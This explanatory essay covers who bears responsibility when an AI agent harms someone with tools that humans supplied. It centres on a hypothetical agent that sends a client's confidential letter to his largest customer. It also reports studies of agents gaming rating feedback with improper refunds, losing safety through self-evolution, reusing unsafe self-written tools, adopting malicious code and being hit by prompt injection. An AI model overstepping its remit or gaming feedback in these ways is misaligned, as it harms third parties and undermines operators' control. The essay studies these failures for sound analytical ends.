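# Responsibility when a self-improving AI agent chooses among tools that humans supplied

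## The parties, the tools and the senses of responsibility

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. People supply the goal, the software tools and the permissions, and the agent decides which tools to use, in what order and in what combination. Sometimes the agent does something that none of those people asked for and that leaves someone worse off. Lawyers, philosophers and legislators disagree about who is then responsible: the company that trained the model, the supplier of a tool, the business that set the agent up, the person who gave it the task, or nobody.

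In a hypothetical case, the office manager of a small surveying firm sets up an AI agent and connects it to the firm's email account, a web browser and the firm's client files. A bookkeeper asks the agent to get a builder's overdue invoice paid by Friday. In the files, the agent finds the invoice and a letter in which the builder explains, in confidence, that he is short of cash until spring. It searches the web and learns that his largest customer is a housing association. It then emails the housing association, attaches the letter, and asks it to pay the surveyors directly out of whatever it owes the builder. Alarmed, the housing association gives its next contract to someone else. Nobody at the firm wanted this or had told the agent not to do it, and every tool worked as designed.

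### How an agent uses a tool

A tool is software that an agent can call to act or to get information, such as a browser, a database query or a payment service. The choosing happens in a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. By itself a model can't send an email. It needs an intermediate layer of software, which Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, calls "scaffolding", to connect it to the tools. The whole arrangement runs in a loop:

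1. The scaffolding assembles a text for the model. It contains the manager's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's task and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces text that names one tool and fills in the details: the email tool, say, with an address, a message and an attachment.
3. The scaffolding checks this request against the permissions and, if they allow it, passes it to the tool, which carries it out.
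4. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the loop returns to step 2 until the task is finished or something stops it.

Step 3 is usually deterministic code, so the same request in the same circumstances gives the same result, and a programmer can read the code to see why. Step 2 is the model's choice, and nobody wrote code specifying that a cash-flow letter should go to a housing association. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same distinction. With an agent that operates a browser, for instance, the model takes in a picture of the screen and selects a click at certain coordinates, and the tool then performs it.

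The line isn't perfectly clean. One agent can call another as a tool, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and step 3 then includes a model's choice. Operators can also script parts of the work in advance, which leaves fewer choices to step 2. The check in step 3 only compares a request with permissions, which are technical settings. The surveyors' email tool was allowed to write to any address, so the message went through without any check on whether the manager would have wanted it sent.

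### Who the parties are

Between March and May 2026, IMDA brought together more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, for its discussion paper. They agreed on seven kinds of party and drew up a working list of what each does and doesn't control.

| Party | Shorter name | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
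| Tooling provider | Tool supplier | The tool's code, functions and security; who may connect to it and how often | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider | – | Terms of use and security of the platform on which others build agents; which models and applications it hosts | What agents people build there, and for what |
| System provider | Operator, if it also runs the agent | The agent's design: standing instructions, choice of tools, approval steps | How customers use the agent, and the data they feed it |
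| Deployer | Operator | Which data the agent can read, change or delete; extra instructions; human oversight | Flaws in a design it bought; failures of outside tools |
| End user | User | The wording of the task, limits set in it, approvals when the agent asks for them | The same flaws and failures |
| Third party | – | Almost nothing; can complain or seek a remedy | Everything upstream |

The surveyors are the operator, the bookkeeper is the user, and the builder is the third party. An operator, which many laws call a "deployer", is whoever sets up and runs an agent, choosing its model, tools, permissions and standing instructions. If the office manager assembled the agent herself, she made all those choices. If the firm bought a finished "accounts assistant", the vendor chose the tools and the surveyors chose only which files it could open, so we have to ask separately what the vendor and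 the surveyors ought to have done.

One firm can also hold several roles. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has its own AI models, builds a coding agent named CodeBuddy, and has its own engineers use it, according to IMDA. That makes it developer, system provider, deployer and, through its staff, user. When something goes wrong inside such a firm, it is clear which company to approach. The surveyors' case is harder because the roles in the table belong to different businesses. The developer has the most influence over the model's general habits but has never heard of the builder. The tool supplier wrote the code that delivered the damaging message but had no say in whether to send it. Where an agent writes a new tool for itself, no outside supplier fills that role.

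Interface proposes that liability should follow control along a scale of five levels of autonomy. The user is mostly responsible at the lowest level, where they oversee a narrow task, and the developers and providers are mostly responsible at the highest, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the person in the driving seat is not liable for how the car drives itself. The principle is attractive, but the analogy overlooks the choice of tools. Someone who buys a self-driving car doesn't choose its steering gear, whereas the surveyors chose to give one agent both the confidential files and an unrestricted email account. The operator's decisions can determine most of what even a highly autonomous agent is able to do, so the scale should include the operator as well as the user and developer.

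### Five senses of "responsible"

If the builder asks who is responsible, one person may name whoever caused the loss and another whoever must pay, and both can be right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility* lists his four senses of responsibility as role, causal, liability and capacity, the last meaning the mental powers that make a person answerable at all. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) keep the first three and replace capacity with moral responsibility. With agents, it helps to distinguish a fifth sense, the duty to explain and repair.

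Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense. Porter and colleagues ask only whether an actor was *a* cause, and they test this with the NESS condition, short for Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. The manager's decision to connect the email account, the bookkeeper's task and the builder's decision to put his troubles in a letter all pass this test. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood in the same sense, so causal responsibility implies little about blame.

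People have duties because of their roles, even before anything has gone wrong. Tognazzini gives the example of a new father, who is responsible for caring for his child. Similarly, an office manager is responsible for keeping clients' letters private. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. These conditions limit how firms can assign people to supervise agents. A bookkeeper who is told to watch every step the agent takes, and also to do a full day's bookkeeping, has been assigned a duty she can't perform. On this account, the agent has tasks but no duties.

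A person must do more than cause harm to deserve blame. Porter and colleagues require that she caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care that others were entitled to expect. In Tognazzini's example, a party guest who knocks over a vase has caused the breakage whatever his state of mind, but if he did it out of malice, the host also has grounds to resent him. The bookkeeper would deserve blame if she had read the draft addressed to the housing association, seen what was attached, and let it go out because it was nearly five o'clock.

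Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it doesn't always depend on blame. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car in the course of his work, his employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained him well. A manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

That leaves explaining and repairing. Imagine that the manager telephones the builder, tells him what the agent sent and which settings let it do so, and writes to the housing association to put things right. She owes him this whether or not she was careless. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on the supervision of agents, sets out an order: the person in charge first owes reasons, and if she can justify or excuse what happened, the presumptive route from there to blame is closed. If she can do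 neither, it stays open. (Repair need not fall to the same person as explanation. An insurer can do the paying.)

Not all philosophers divide responsibility this way. On what Tognazzini calls the accountability view, to be morally responsible is to owe an account of one's conduct. On the more popular view, which derives from P. F. Strawson, it is to be a fitting target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. Separating accountability from blame is useful here because blame requires control and foresight, and the people around an agent may have had little of either, whereas one can nearly always ask somebody which tools they connected and why.

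These senses partly build on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility. Their scheme fits negligence most neatly, the ordinary legal claim that someone failed to take reasonable care. They mention employers' liability for employees' wrongs but leave it out of their diagram.

Different senses of responsibility can fall on different parties, as a death in Arizona shows. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman, Elaine Herzberg. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver, whose role was to act as the last safeguard, was negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures at Uber. Those failures were among the causes of the death, and the company had duties to build in adequate protections and maintain a culture of safety. Yet prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving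 unit, and only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, carried criminal liability. The criminal outcome is therefore a poor guide to who caused the death or who deserved blame for it. The driver was also in no position to explain why the car's systems failed. Writers on automation call this pattern a "liability sink" when the nearest human absorbs the legal consequences and a "moral crumple zone" when she absorbs the blame; in the surveyors' office, the nearest human is the bookkeeper.

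### Why the agent cannot be the legal answer

The agent did it in the causal sense, but that doesn't help the builder legally. As Porter and colleagues note, an AI system is not a legal person in any legal system, so he can't sue it. The members of IMDA's group took the same position. The agent also has nothing to pay him with. A company isn't a human being either, but legislators have made it a legal person, and it can own assets.

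Air Canada tried something close to this defence. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, recounts that the airline told a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and should be responsible for what it had told him. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. One small-claims ruling about software that only answered a question is weak authority for cases about agents that act, but it's hard to see why giving the software more power to act would strengthen the argument.

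Some people propose changing the law to make AI systems legal persons, so that they could hold insurance and victims would have a definite party to sue. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* summarizes critics' objections that this would let the humans behind the system escape responsibility, and that any penalty would fall on a human owner or an insurer anyway. The proposal is more persuasive when an AI that causes harm has no identifiable owner, a case raised in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), but the surveyors' agent has an identifiable owner.

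Ruling the agent out can increase the blame placed on others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in one-paragraph cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a data loss and a leaked manuscript. Each participant divided the fault among the victim, the business deploying the system, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. In the first round, 36% put some blame on the system. In the second, that blame often moved to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on how it is calculated. The participants were online volunteers, and no comparison group divided the fault twice without the legal instruction, so some of the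 movement may be second thoughts. The shift still matters to the builder, because a jury might hold his frank letter to his surveyors against him.

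## How an agent comes to have capabilities its operator did not specify

The surveyors' office manager approved an email account, a web browser and a set of client files for her agent. The agent was able to tell a builder's best customer that the builder was short of cash, which she had never approved. Responsibility for this depends partly on how the agent gained that ability and which human choices were needed for it.

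### Capability as a joint product

A capability is something that an agent can in fact bring about. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a set of four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $mem$ is the memory (notes on past work that the scaffolding feeds back to the model), $\mathcal{T}$ is the tools, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the workflow (the order in which the system runs its steps and checks). Permissions have no symbol, so it's simplest to count them as part of the tools. An email tool that can write only to the firm's staff lets an agent do much less than one that can write to anybody.

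The components produce the agent's conduct together, so changing one can change what the agent does even if the others stay the same. Two tests show this with changes that would not appear in a list of the agent's tools. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent save lessons from its own past work. With the same model throughout, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had the saved lessons and 54.4% afterwards. In the other test, an automatic process rearranged an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to get better scores on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then picked from them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the picking step favoured the most detailed answer.

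Suppose a reviewer approves ten tools, one at a time. An agent that makes three calls in a row can use any of the ten each time, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences. Approving an eleventh tool raises the total to 1,331.

The count exaggerates the danger, since most of the sequences are pointless or harmless, but it also leaves out what goes into each call. The surveyors' agent had three tools and therefore only 27 sequences of three calls. In one of them, it opens the builder's file, searches the web and sends an email. The agent followed that sequence when it harmed the builder, but it would follow the same one to look up his new address and send him a polite reminder, so even a reviewer who approved every sequence separately wouldn't know what the agent could do.

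A more practical approach is to identify which tools can read confidential material and which can send information out of the firm. If three of the ten can read it and two can send information out, the reviewer has six pairs to consider.

### Four routes to an unspecified capability

An agent may use a supplied tool in a way nobody expected. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers rated it. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60, its score on the researchers' safety test had collapsed. The refund function worked as its supplier designed it to, and no outsider had attacked the agent.

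An agent can also combine supplied tools to do things that no single tool can do. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Both are ordinary office software, but an agent that has both can send private data to strangers. The surveyors' agent read private data from files, found a stranger through a web search, and emailed the data to that stranger.

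Some agents look for tools that nobody supplied. An agent that needs to convert an unusual file format might search GitHub, where programmers publicly share code, and turn a project that seems suitable into a tool. The project may convert the file but also contain a hidden function that copies data to somebody else.

An agent can write its own tools. In a case that Shao and colleagues constructed, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records. The tool removed only the kinds of details on a fixed list, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

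Different human choices make each route possible:

| Route | What the operator chose | What others chose |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected use of a supplied tool | To supply the tool without narrowing its permissions and, in the refund case, to let the agent learn from ratings | The tool supplier offered the function without conditions |
| Combination of supplied tools | To connect both tools to one agent, with no check on what passes from one to the other | The developer trained the model to make calls in series |
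| Adoption of an outside tool | To let the agent search for, install and run outside code | Someone published the code, and a site listed it |
| A tool the agent wrote | To let the agent run its own code and keep it for later tasks | Whoever built the scaffolding decided whether anyone reviews a new tool before the agent saves it |

If the operator bought a finished agent, the vendor may have made several of the choices in the middle column. A single incident can involve more than one route, as when an agent writes a tool that joins two supplied ones. The operator appears in every row, which means the operator's choice is one cause of the harm, but not necessarily a careless one.

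### How an agent selects a tool

The scaffolding can easily fit descriptions of three tools into the text it gives the model, but an agent with access to a public registry of thousands of tools has to search the registry first. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this usually works. Software retrieves a short list of tools whose descriptions resemble the request, and the scaffolding puts only those tools' names, descriptions and required inputs into the model's text. The call and its execution then follow the usual loop.

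The model typically chooses a tool based on the supplier's description, without having seen the tool's code or tried it out. Suppliers earn money when agents call their tools.

To find out how far superficial features affect the choice, Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real tools. All five tools in a group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They put 100 requests per group to each of seven models, and rotated the list so that every tool took a turn at the top. A model with no preference would pick each tool 20% of the time. They measured the departure from an even split as

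$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of tools and $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to tool $i$. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. A model that gave 60% of its choices to one tool and 10% to each of the other four would score 0.4. The researchers worked out one score for the tool and another for its position in the list, and averaged them. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38.

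Tools' descriptions affected the choices more than their names did. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Google's Gemini changed about a third of its choices. They also gave a small model extra training on text full of references to one particular tool, and that tool's share of the choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This is still below the 20% that an even split would give, so exposure in training explains only part of the preference. Even so, a developer can unintentionally bias an agent towards a supplier through the contents of the training data.

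Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested sales language by giving two small OpenAI models one request and two listings that differed in a single respect. Four kinds of praise that made no checkable claim, such as "world-class", together raised a tool's share of the picks by about 43 percentage points. Position had a larger effect. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports the same preference for the first tool in two older models. In Wang's exploratory tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool and picked the first only 21% of the time.

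Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job, but only when the tool failed to meet a numerical requirement. When asked to handle a 300 MB file, the smaller model chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials, compared with 50% when the listing contained no praise. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Praise also hardly ever led them to choose a tool that asked for unnecessary personal data, though the requests in that test included an explicit statement that no personal data was needed.

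These results seem to conflict with those of Blankenstein and colleagues, who found little consistent link between promotional wording and a tool's popularity. The studies' designs probably explain the difference. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways at once, whereas Wang varied only the praise. Praise can therefore strongly affect the choice between near-identical tools and still explain little of the variation in popularity across a whole market. Wang's main results also cover only two small models, and he calls them provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. Larger models showed noticeably less bias in *BiasBusters*.

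IMDA's working list correctly notes that a tool supplier doesn't control when an agent calls its tool. But a supplier who writes the tool's description can influence that choice, and one who praises a tool while obscuring its limits may share responsibility for a bad choice. The operator and the registry can also influence the choice, because they can change what the model sees. Wang found that putting each tool's limits in separate fields, with no sales text, raised the smaller model's correct choices from 49% to 88% when the right choice depended on a numeric limit. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model filter out unsuitable tools, then chose among the rest at random. Warning the agent was much less effective. A standing instruction that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models Wang tested.

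### How an agent adds to its own tools

A self-improving agent lastingly changes its own tools, memory, instructions, code or model, and so changes what it can do later. Shao and colleagues write one round of this as

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

where $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did on a task, $r$ is the feedback it got, and $f$ is the procedure that turns these into a new version of the agent. At the start at least, people choose both the procedure and the kind of feedback. The feedback usually measures how well the agent performed the task. If a harmful shortcut raises the score, nothing in the formula counts against it.

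Lin and colleagues use a narrower definition that also requires the agent to decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. This would exclude an agent whose owner clicks "approve" on every new tool, even though its capabilities grow in the same way. The wider definition is more useful for questions of responsibility because the owner's approval is one of the choices we want to assess.

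*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure for writing a tool. The agent first looks for a stored skill that fits the task. If it finds none, it drafts a new one and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. If the draft passes, the agent stores and uses it; if it fails, the agent refers the task to a human. New tools that pass therefore go into use without human review. The tests also check only whether a tool does what the agent intended, not whether the operator would have wanted it.

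Lin and colleagues divide the growth of a tool library into four operations, which they call Create, Select, Refine and Reuse. Suppose the surveyors' agent writes a script that gathers the documents in a client's folder and emails them with a payment reminder (Create). The next month it finds the script in its library and judges that it fits the task (Select). After a complaint that the reminders arrive one at a time, it rewrites the script to send them in batches (Refine). Later it uses the script for a new group of clients (Reuse). The earlier clients' folders held only invoices, but the new clients' folders also hold private letters, and the script sends those too. None of the four operations looks alarming on its own, and the script was harmless in the setting the agent wrote it for.

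Lin and colleagues expect an agent's capabilities only to increase over many rounds of self-improvement, and they expect the increase to be effectively irreversible. They call this the "capability ratchet". A tool that helps with tasks stays in the library, and the agent can combine each new tool with all the old ones. Nothing in the process favours an agent that can do less. Tools that check inputs or permissions slow the agent down, so a process that rewards speed and success will tend to drop them.

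They argue for this but did not measure it by following a tool library over many rounds. Their most striking number, a 40% loss of safety after 50 generations, comes from assuming that an agent loses 1% of its remaining safety each generation, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. They take their figures for unsafe tool-making from Shao and colleagues and repeat an error, giving 76% as the rate for agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 when it is the rate for GPT-4o alone.

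With GPT-5 as the model, all 40 planted attacks survived as saved skills in Hermes, an open-source agent framework that writes skills automatically, whereas OpenClaw, another open-source framework, held all 40 for a person's approval. This is good evidence that a framework's design affects whether planted attacks last, but we don't know how many of the 40 a busy person would have approved.

The word "irreversible" is too strong, since a tool library is a collection of files that an operator can delete. The argument supports only a tendency in agents whose libraries nobody prunes, and whether to prune is also a human choice. Pruning does get harder as the library grows, because the operator has to know what each tool does and which other tools depend on it.

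### Self-improving agents in 2026

An early demonstration was *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison. Their agent edited its own code, and its success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The gain came from better scaffolding and tools, while the underlying model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same.

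By late 2026 researchers were working on changes to nearly every part of an agent. A common unit of change was the *skill*, a package of written instructions and runnable scripts that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey, cites a series of papers from that year on agents that write, revise or practise skills. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026), from October, optimizes skills automatically and warns that an agent may activate the optimized skills without the user's approval. It recommends that people review what the skills do and when they activate before deploying them. *Recursa* (2026), from November, cites work on agents that update both their scaffolding and their model's weights.

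Agents also improve themselves outside research settings. In Hermes, as Lin and colleagues describe it, a background process reviews the agent's recent conversations every few turns and converts what it finds into skills. An operator who installs such a framework with its default settings has an agent that writes its own tools, and may not have thought about this.

Changes to the weights are the hardest for an operator to inspect, because there is no script to read. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after the models trained themselves on tasks they had generated. All of them became less safe, even where the generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards restored only part of the lost safety in the one model the researchers tried it on.

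Self-modification doesn't always make an agent less safe. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that holds their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents on four models and tried 30 attacks in which a web page carries hidden instructions. The attacks' success rate fell for all four models, in one case from 53% to 33%, though for two of them the fall was a single attack out of 30. The agent that rewrote the file may have become more cautious because the forum had an unusually large number of posts about security. So whether an agent becomes more or less safe seems to depend on what it reads, and operators choose, at least roughly, where their agents read.

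### Tests of tools that agents wrote or adopted

Shao and colleagues tested self-written tools with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and gave the agent a chance to write and store a tool. The second looked similar but required a precaution; in the archive example, the new file might contain something malicious. The researchers tested agents based on eight models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they handled the second task safely. On average, they failed to in 65.5% of cases, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was judging its own work, to 76% for GPT-4o.

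Averaged over the eight models, the tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the situation required. This matters for responsibility because a reviewer who inspected every new tool and rejected the flawed ones could still have missed nearly half of the failures. The researchers built each case around a known type of security flaw, so the percentages do not measure failure rates in everyday work. No human programmers took the test for comparison.

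To test outside tools, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, which gave them 371 samples, and had agents on six models turn the projects into tools. The agents' refusal rates ranged from 0.27% to 7.28%. When the researchers told the agent with the highest rate to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, its rate rose to 69.0%.

Liu and colleagues repeated both tests on 11 newer models. Some researchers worked on both studies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the judge, so this isn't an independent check. Agents reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and adopted malicious projects in 82% to 95%. They report that both rates were zero before the agents could change themselves, which follows from the definitions, because an agent that has never made a tool can't reuse one.

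They then added a reminder that self-made and downloaded code may be unsafe. Its effect varied enormously between models:

| Model | Unsafe reuse, before → after reminder | Malicious project adopted, before → after reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% → 20% | 84% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% → 40% | 86% → 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% → 16% | 95% → 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 52% | 88% → 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% → 44% | 89% → 89% |

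The reuse test had only 25 cases, so each case is worth four percentage points and Kimi's apparent deterioration amounts to three cases. The adoption test had 371 cases, and its differences are far too large to be chance. Two operators could put the same sensible sentence in their agents' standing instructions, and one agent would reject nearly all malicious code while the other accepted nearly all of it. The operator chooses the sentence, but how well the agent follows it depends largely on how the developer trained the model. An operator can find out which kind of model she has only by testing it or by relying on someone who has tested it.

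Models also differed in how memory affected them. Liu and colleagues gave agents a record of past actions in which a bad habit had earned good feedback, and then a new request. In the customer-service cases, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely 0% of the time without the record and 100% of the time with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in customer service, sales, medicine and finance. The researchers selected the records to prompt unsafe actions, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would form such habits by itself. But replacing one model with another can change what an agent does with its refund tool, even if the operator leaves the tool, its permissions and the agent's memory unchanged.

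## Whether the agent's choice breaks the causal link to the humans

If a different model, a narrower permission or an empty memory would have prevented a harm, the people who supplied the original model, permission or memory helped to cause it. Courts usually establish this with the but-for test, under which a defendant's act is a cause if the victim would not have been harmed as he was without it. *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking legal systems.

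### Too many causes

Nearly everyone connected with the surveyors' agent passes the but-for test. The agent could not have chosen to write to the housing association without the developer's model, or delivered the letter without the supplier's email tool. The manager, the bookkeeper and even the builder pass too. The problem is that the test counts too many things as causes. Moore's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, for which Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity were both probably necessary.

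Courts sometimes narrow the test by considering only the careless part of what someone did. In one American case, a tree fell on a train that was going too fast. A slower train would have escaped the tree, but so would a faster one, so the speeding as such made no difference. In the surveyors' case, the manager may have been careless in letting the agent write to any address. If she had limited it to the client's address, the housing association would never have received the letter, so she still passes the test. The email supplier probably no longer passes, because an email tool is meant to send messages to any address, and supplying one was not careless. This version is more useful, but we can apply it only after deciding what each party did wrong.

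The but-for test can also leave no one responsible. Suppose the developer proves that the surveyors would otherwise have bought a rival's model, which would have sent the same letter. The developer's model then made no difference, and the rival could have made the same argument if the surveyors had bought from it instead. The NESS condition that Porter and colleagues use avoids this result because only conditions that actually existed count, and the rival's model wasn't one of them.

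Because so many people qualify as factual causes, lawyers apply a further requirement called proximate or legal cause. One of its several tests concerns what happened between the defendant's act and the harm.

### The case for a break in the chain

A later act "breaks the chain" between a harm and whatever made it possible if someone performs that act deliberately to bring about the harm. Suppose someone wrongly blocks a footpath, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route along a canal. If she falls in, we would naturally say that the person who blocked the path caused her injury, but if a passer-by throws her in, we would attribute the injury to the passer-by. The example comes from Tony Honoré's entry *Causation in the Law* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He had developed the underlying idea with H. L. A. Hart in a 1959 book.

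A defendant could apply this idea to an agent as follows:

1. If another actor freely and deliberately brings about a harm, then people whose earlier acts only made the harm possible are not its legal cause.
2. The agent brought about the builder's loss by choosing to send his letter, and the developer, supplier, manager and bookkeeper only made that choice possible.
3. The agent's choice was free and deliberate.
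4. Therefore, none of the four is the legal cause of the builder's loss.

The argument has some force. If a temporary clerk had done the same thing with the same files, most people would blame the clerk first. (The firm might still have to pay, but Honoré points out that employers pay in such cases because they bear the risk of their employees' wrongs, and not because they caused the harm.)

Honoré also explains why we limit causal responsibility in this way. When a student passes an examination, her parents, teachers and doctor all made it possible. If we credited each of them equally, the success would no longer be distinctively hers, and the same is true of failures. He thinks limiting what we attribute to each person helps give people a sense of who they are. This reason doesn't carry over well to the surveyors' agent. Nobody's sense of identity depends on crediting the letter to the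 agent alone, and when the agent collects an invoice without incident, the surveyors treat the money as their own achievement.

### Whether the agent's choice is the right kind of act

Even when a human performs the later act, it usually doesn't break the causal chain. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions an intervening actor must meet to break it under English and American law. The right-hand column shows how those conditions apply to the surveyors' agent.

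| The later actor must | Does the agent meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Act after the defendant, not alongside them | Yes |
| Make a significant causal contribution | Yes |
| Have a motive that the defendant did not supply | No. The bookkeeper told it to get the invoice paid, and it was trying to do so |
| Be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm | Probably not. It was pursuing the money, not the loss of a contract |
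| Act voluntarily, not by reflex or while asleep | Unclear, because the condition presupposes a body and a will |
| Act free of threats, natural necessity and legal duty | Apparently |
| Be a responsible agent, not very young or insane, for example | Not in law; philosophers dispute the rest |

The condition about motive is the most useful one here because we can apply it without a theory of machine minds. Operators and users give agents goals to pursue, which is the point of having agents. Self-improvement doesn't obviously change this. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues simulated came to treat high ratings as a reason to give money away, but people had supplied the ratings and arranged for the agent to learn from them. The condition would be easier to meet if the agent had followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. But the stranger is a human who may meet every condition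 on the list, so the defendant would not need to rely on the agent's freedom.

An AI system's lack of legal personhood doesn't settle whether its choice breaks the causal chain. If a diplomat with immunity from lawsuits deliberately burns down a house, his immunity doesn't make the person who left the matches out the cause of the fire. Small children are legal persons, but their acts usually don't break the chain. The test seems to be whether the actor can understand reasons against an act and be guided by them. An agent that can write a sensible paragraph about confidentiality appears to have part of this ability. Someone who thinks it has all of it still has to explain how its choice meets the conditions about motive and culpability.

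### Freak events and foreseeable ones

A defendant can argue that the agent's action was a freak event instead of claiming that the agent acted freely. Courts also treat the causal chain as broken by an extraordinarily large flood or an extremely unlikely coincidence, even though nobody chose either one. I think this argument is stronger because it depends on how agents actually behave.

The tests in the last section make it hard to call such behaviour freakish. They don't show how often agents fail in everyday work, but anyone who knows of them has reason to expect that agents will sometimes use tools in unwanted ways. Whether an event seems freakish also depends on how we describe it. "The agent sent a confidential document to an outsider" sounds fairly ordinary, while "the agent sent a builder's private letter to the one customer whose goodwill he most needed" sounds freakish. Honoré raises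 the same difficulty about the canal when he asks whether the risk of being pushed in is different from the risk of falling in.

Foreseeability also weakens the first premise of the argument, even where the later actor is human. Some courts decide whether an intervention breaks the chain by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Others ask whether the harm falls within the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. In Moore's example, dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and he bleeds to death, that harm falls outside the risk. The builder's loss looks more like the explosion. If it was careless to give the agent confidential files and an unrestricted email account, that was because the agent might send the files to the wrong person, which it did. Whether it was careless is a separate question, which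 depends on what a reasonable operator would have foreseen and done.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has partly settled this question by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

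The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and it lets defendants present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the builder sued the surveyors in California, they could not defend themselves by saying that the agent had decided on its own to write to the housing association. They could still argue that:

- the housing association had already chosen another contractor before the email arrived, so the email made no difference;
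- nobody in their position could have foreseen a message of this kind;
- the vendor that sold them the agent had carelessly left out an approval step.

The hard case is one where a defendant argues that the agent's choice was so unforeseeable that it broke the causal chain. This argument resembles the barred defence, but it also relies on evidence that the statute allows. The most natural reading is that a defendant may use the facts of an event to show that it was unforeseeable, but may not rely on the agent's autonomy alone.

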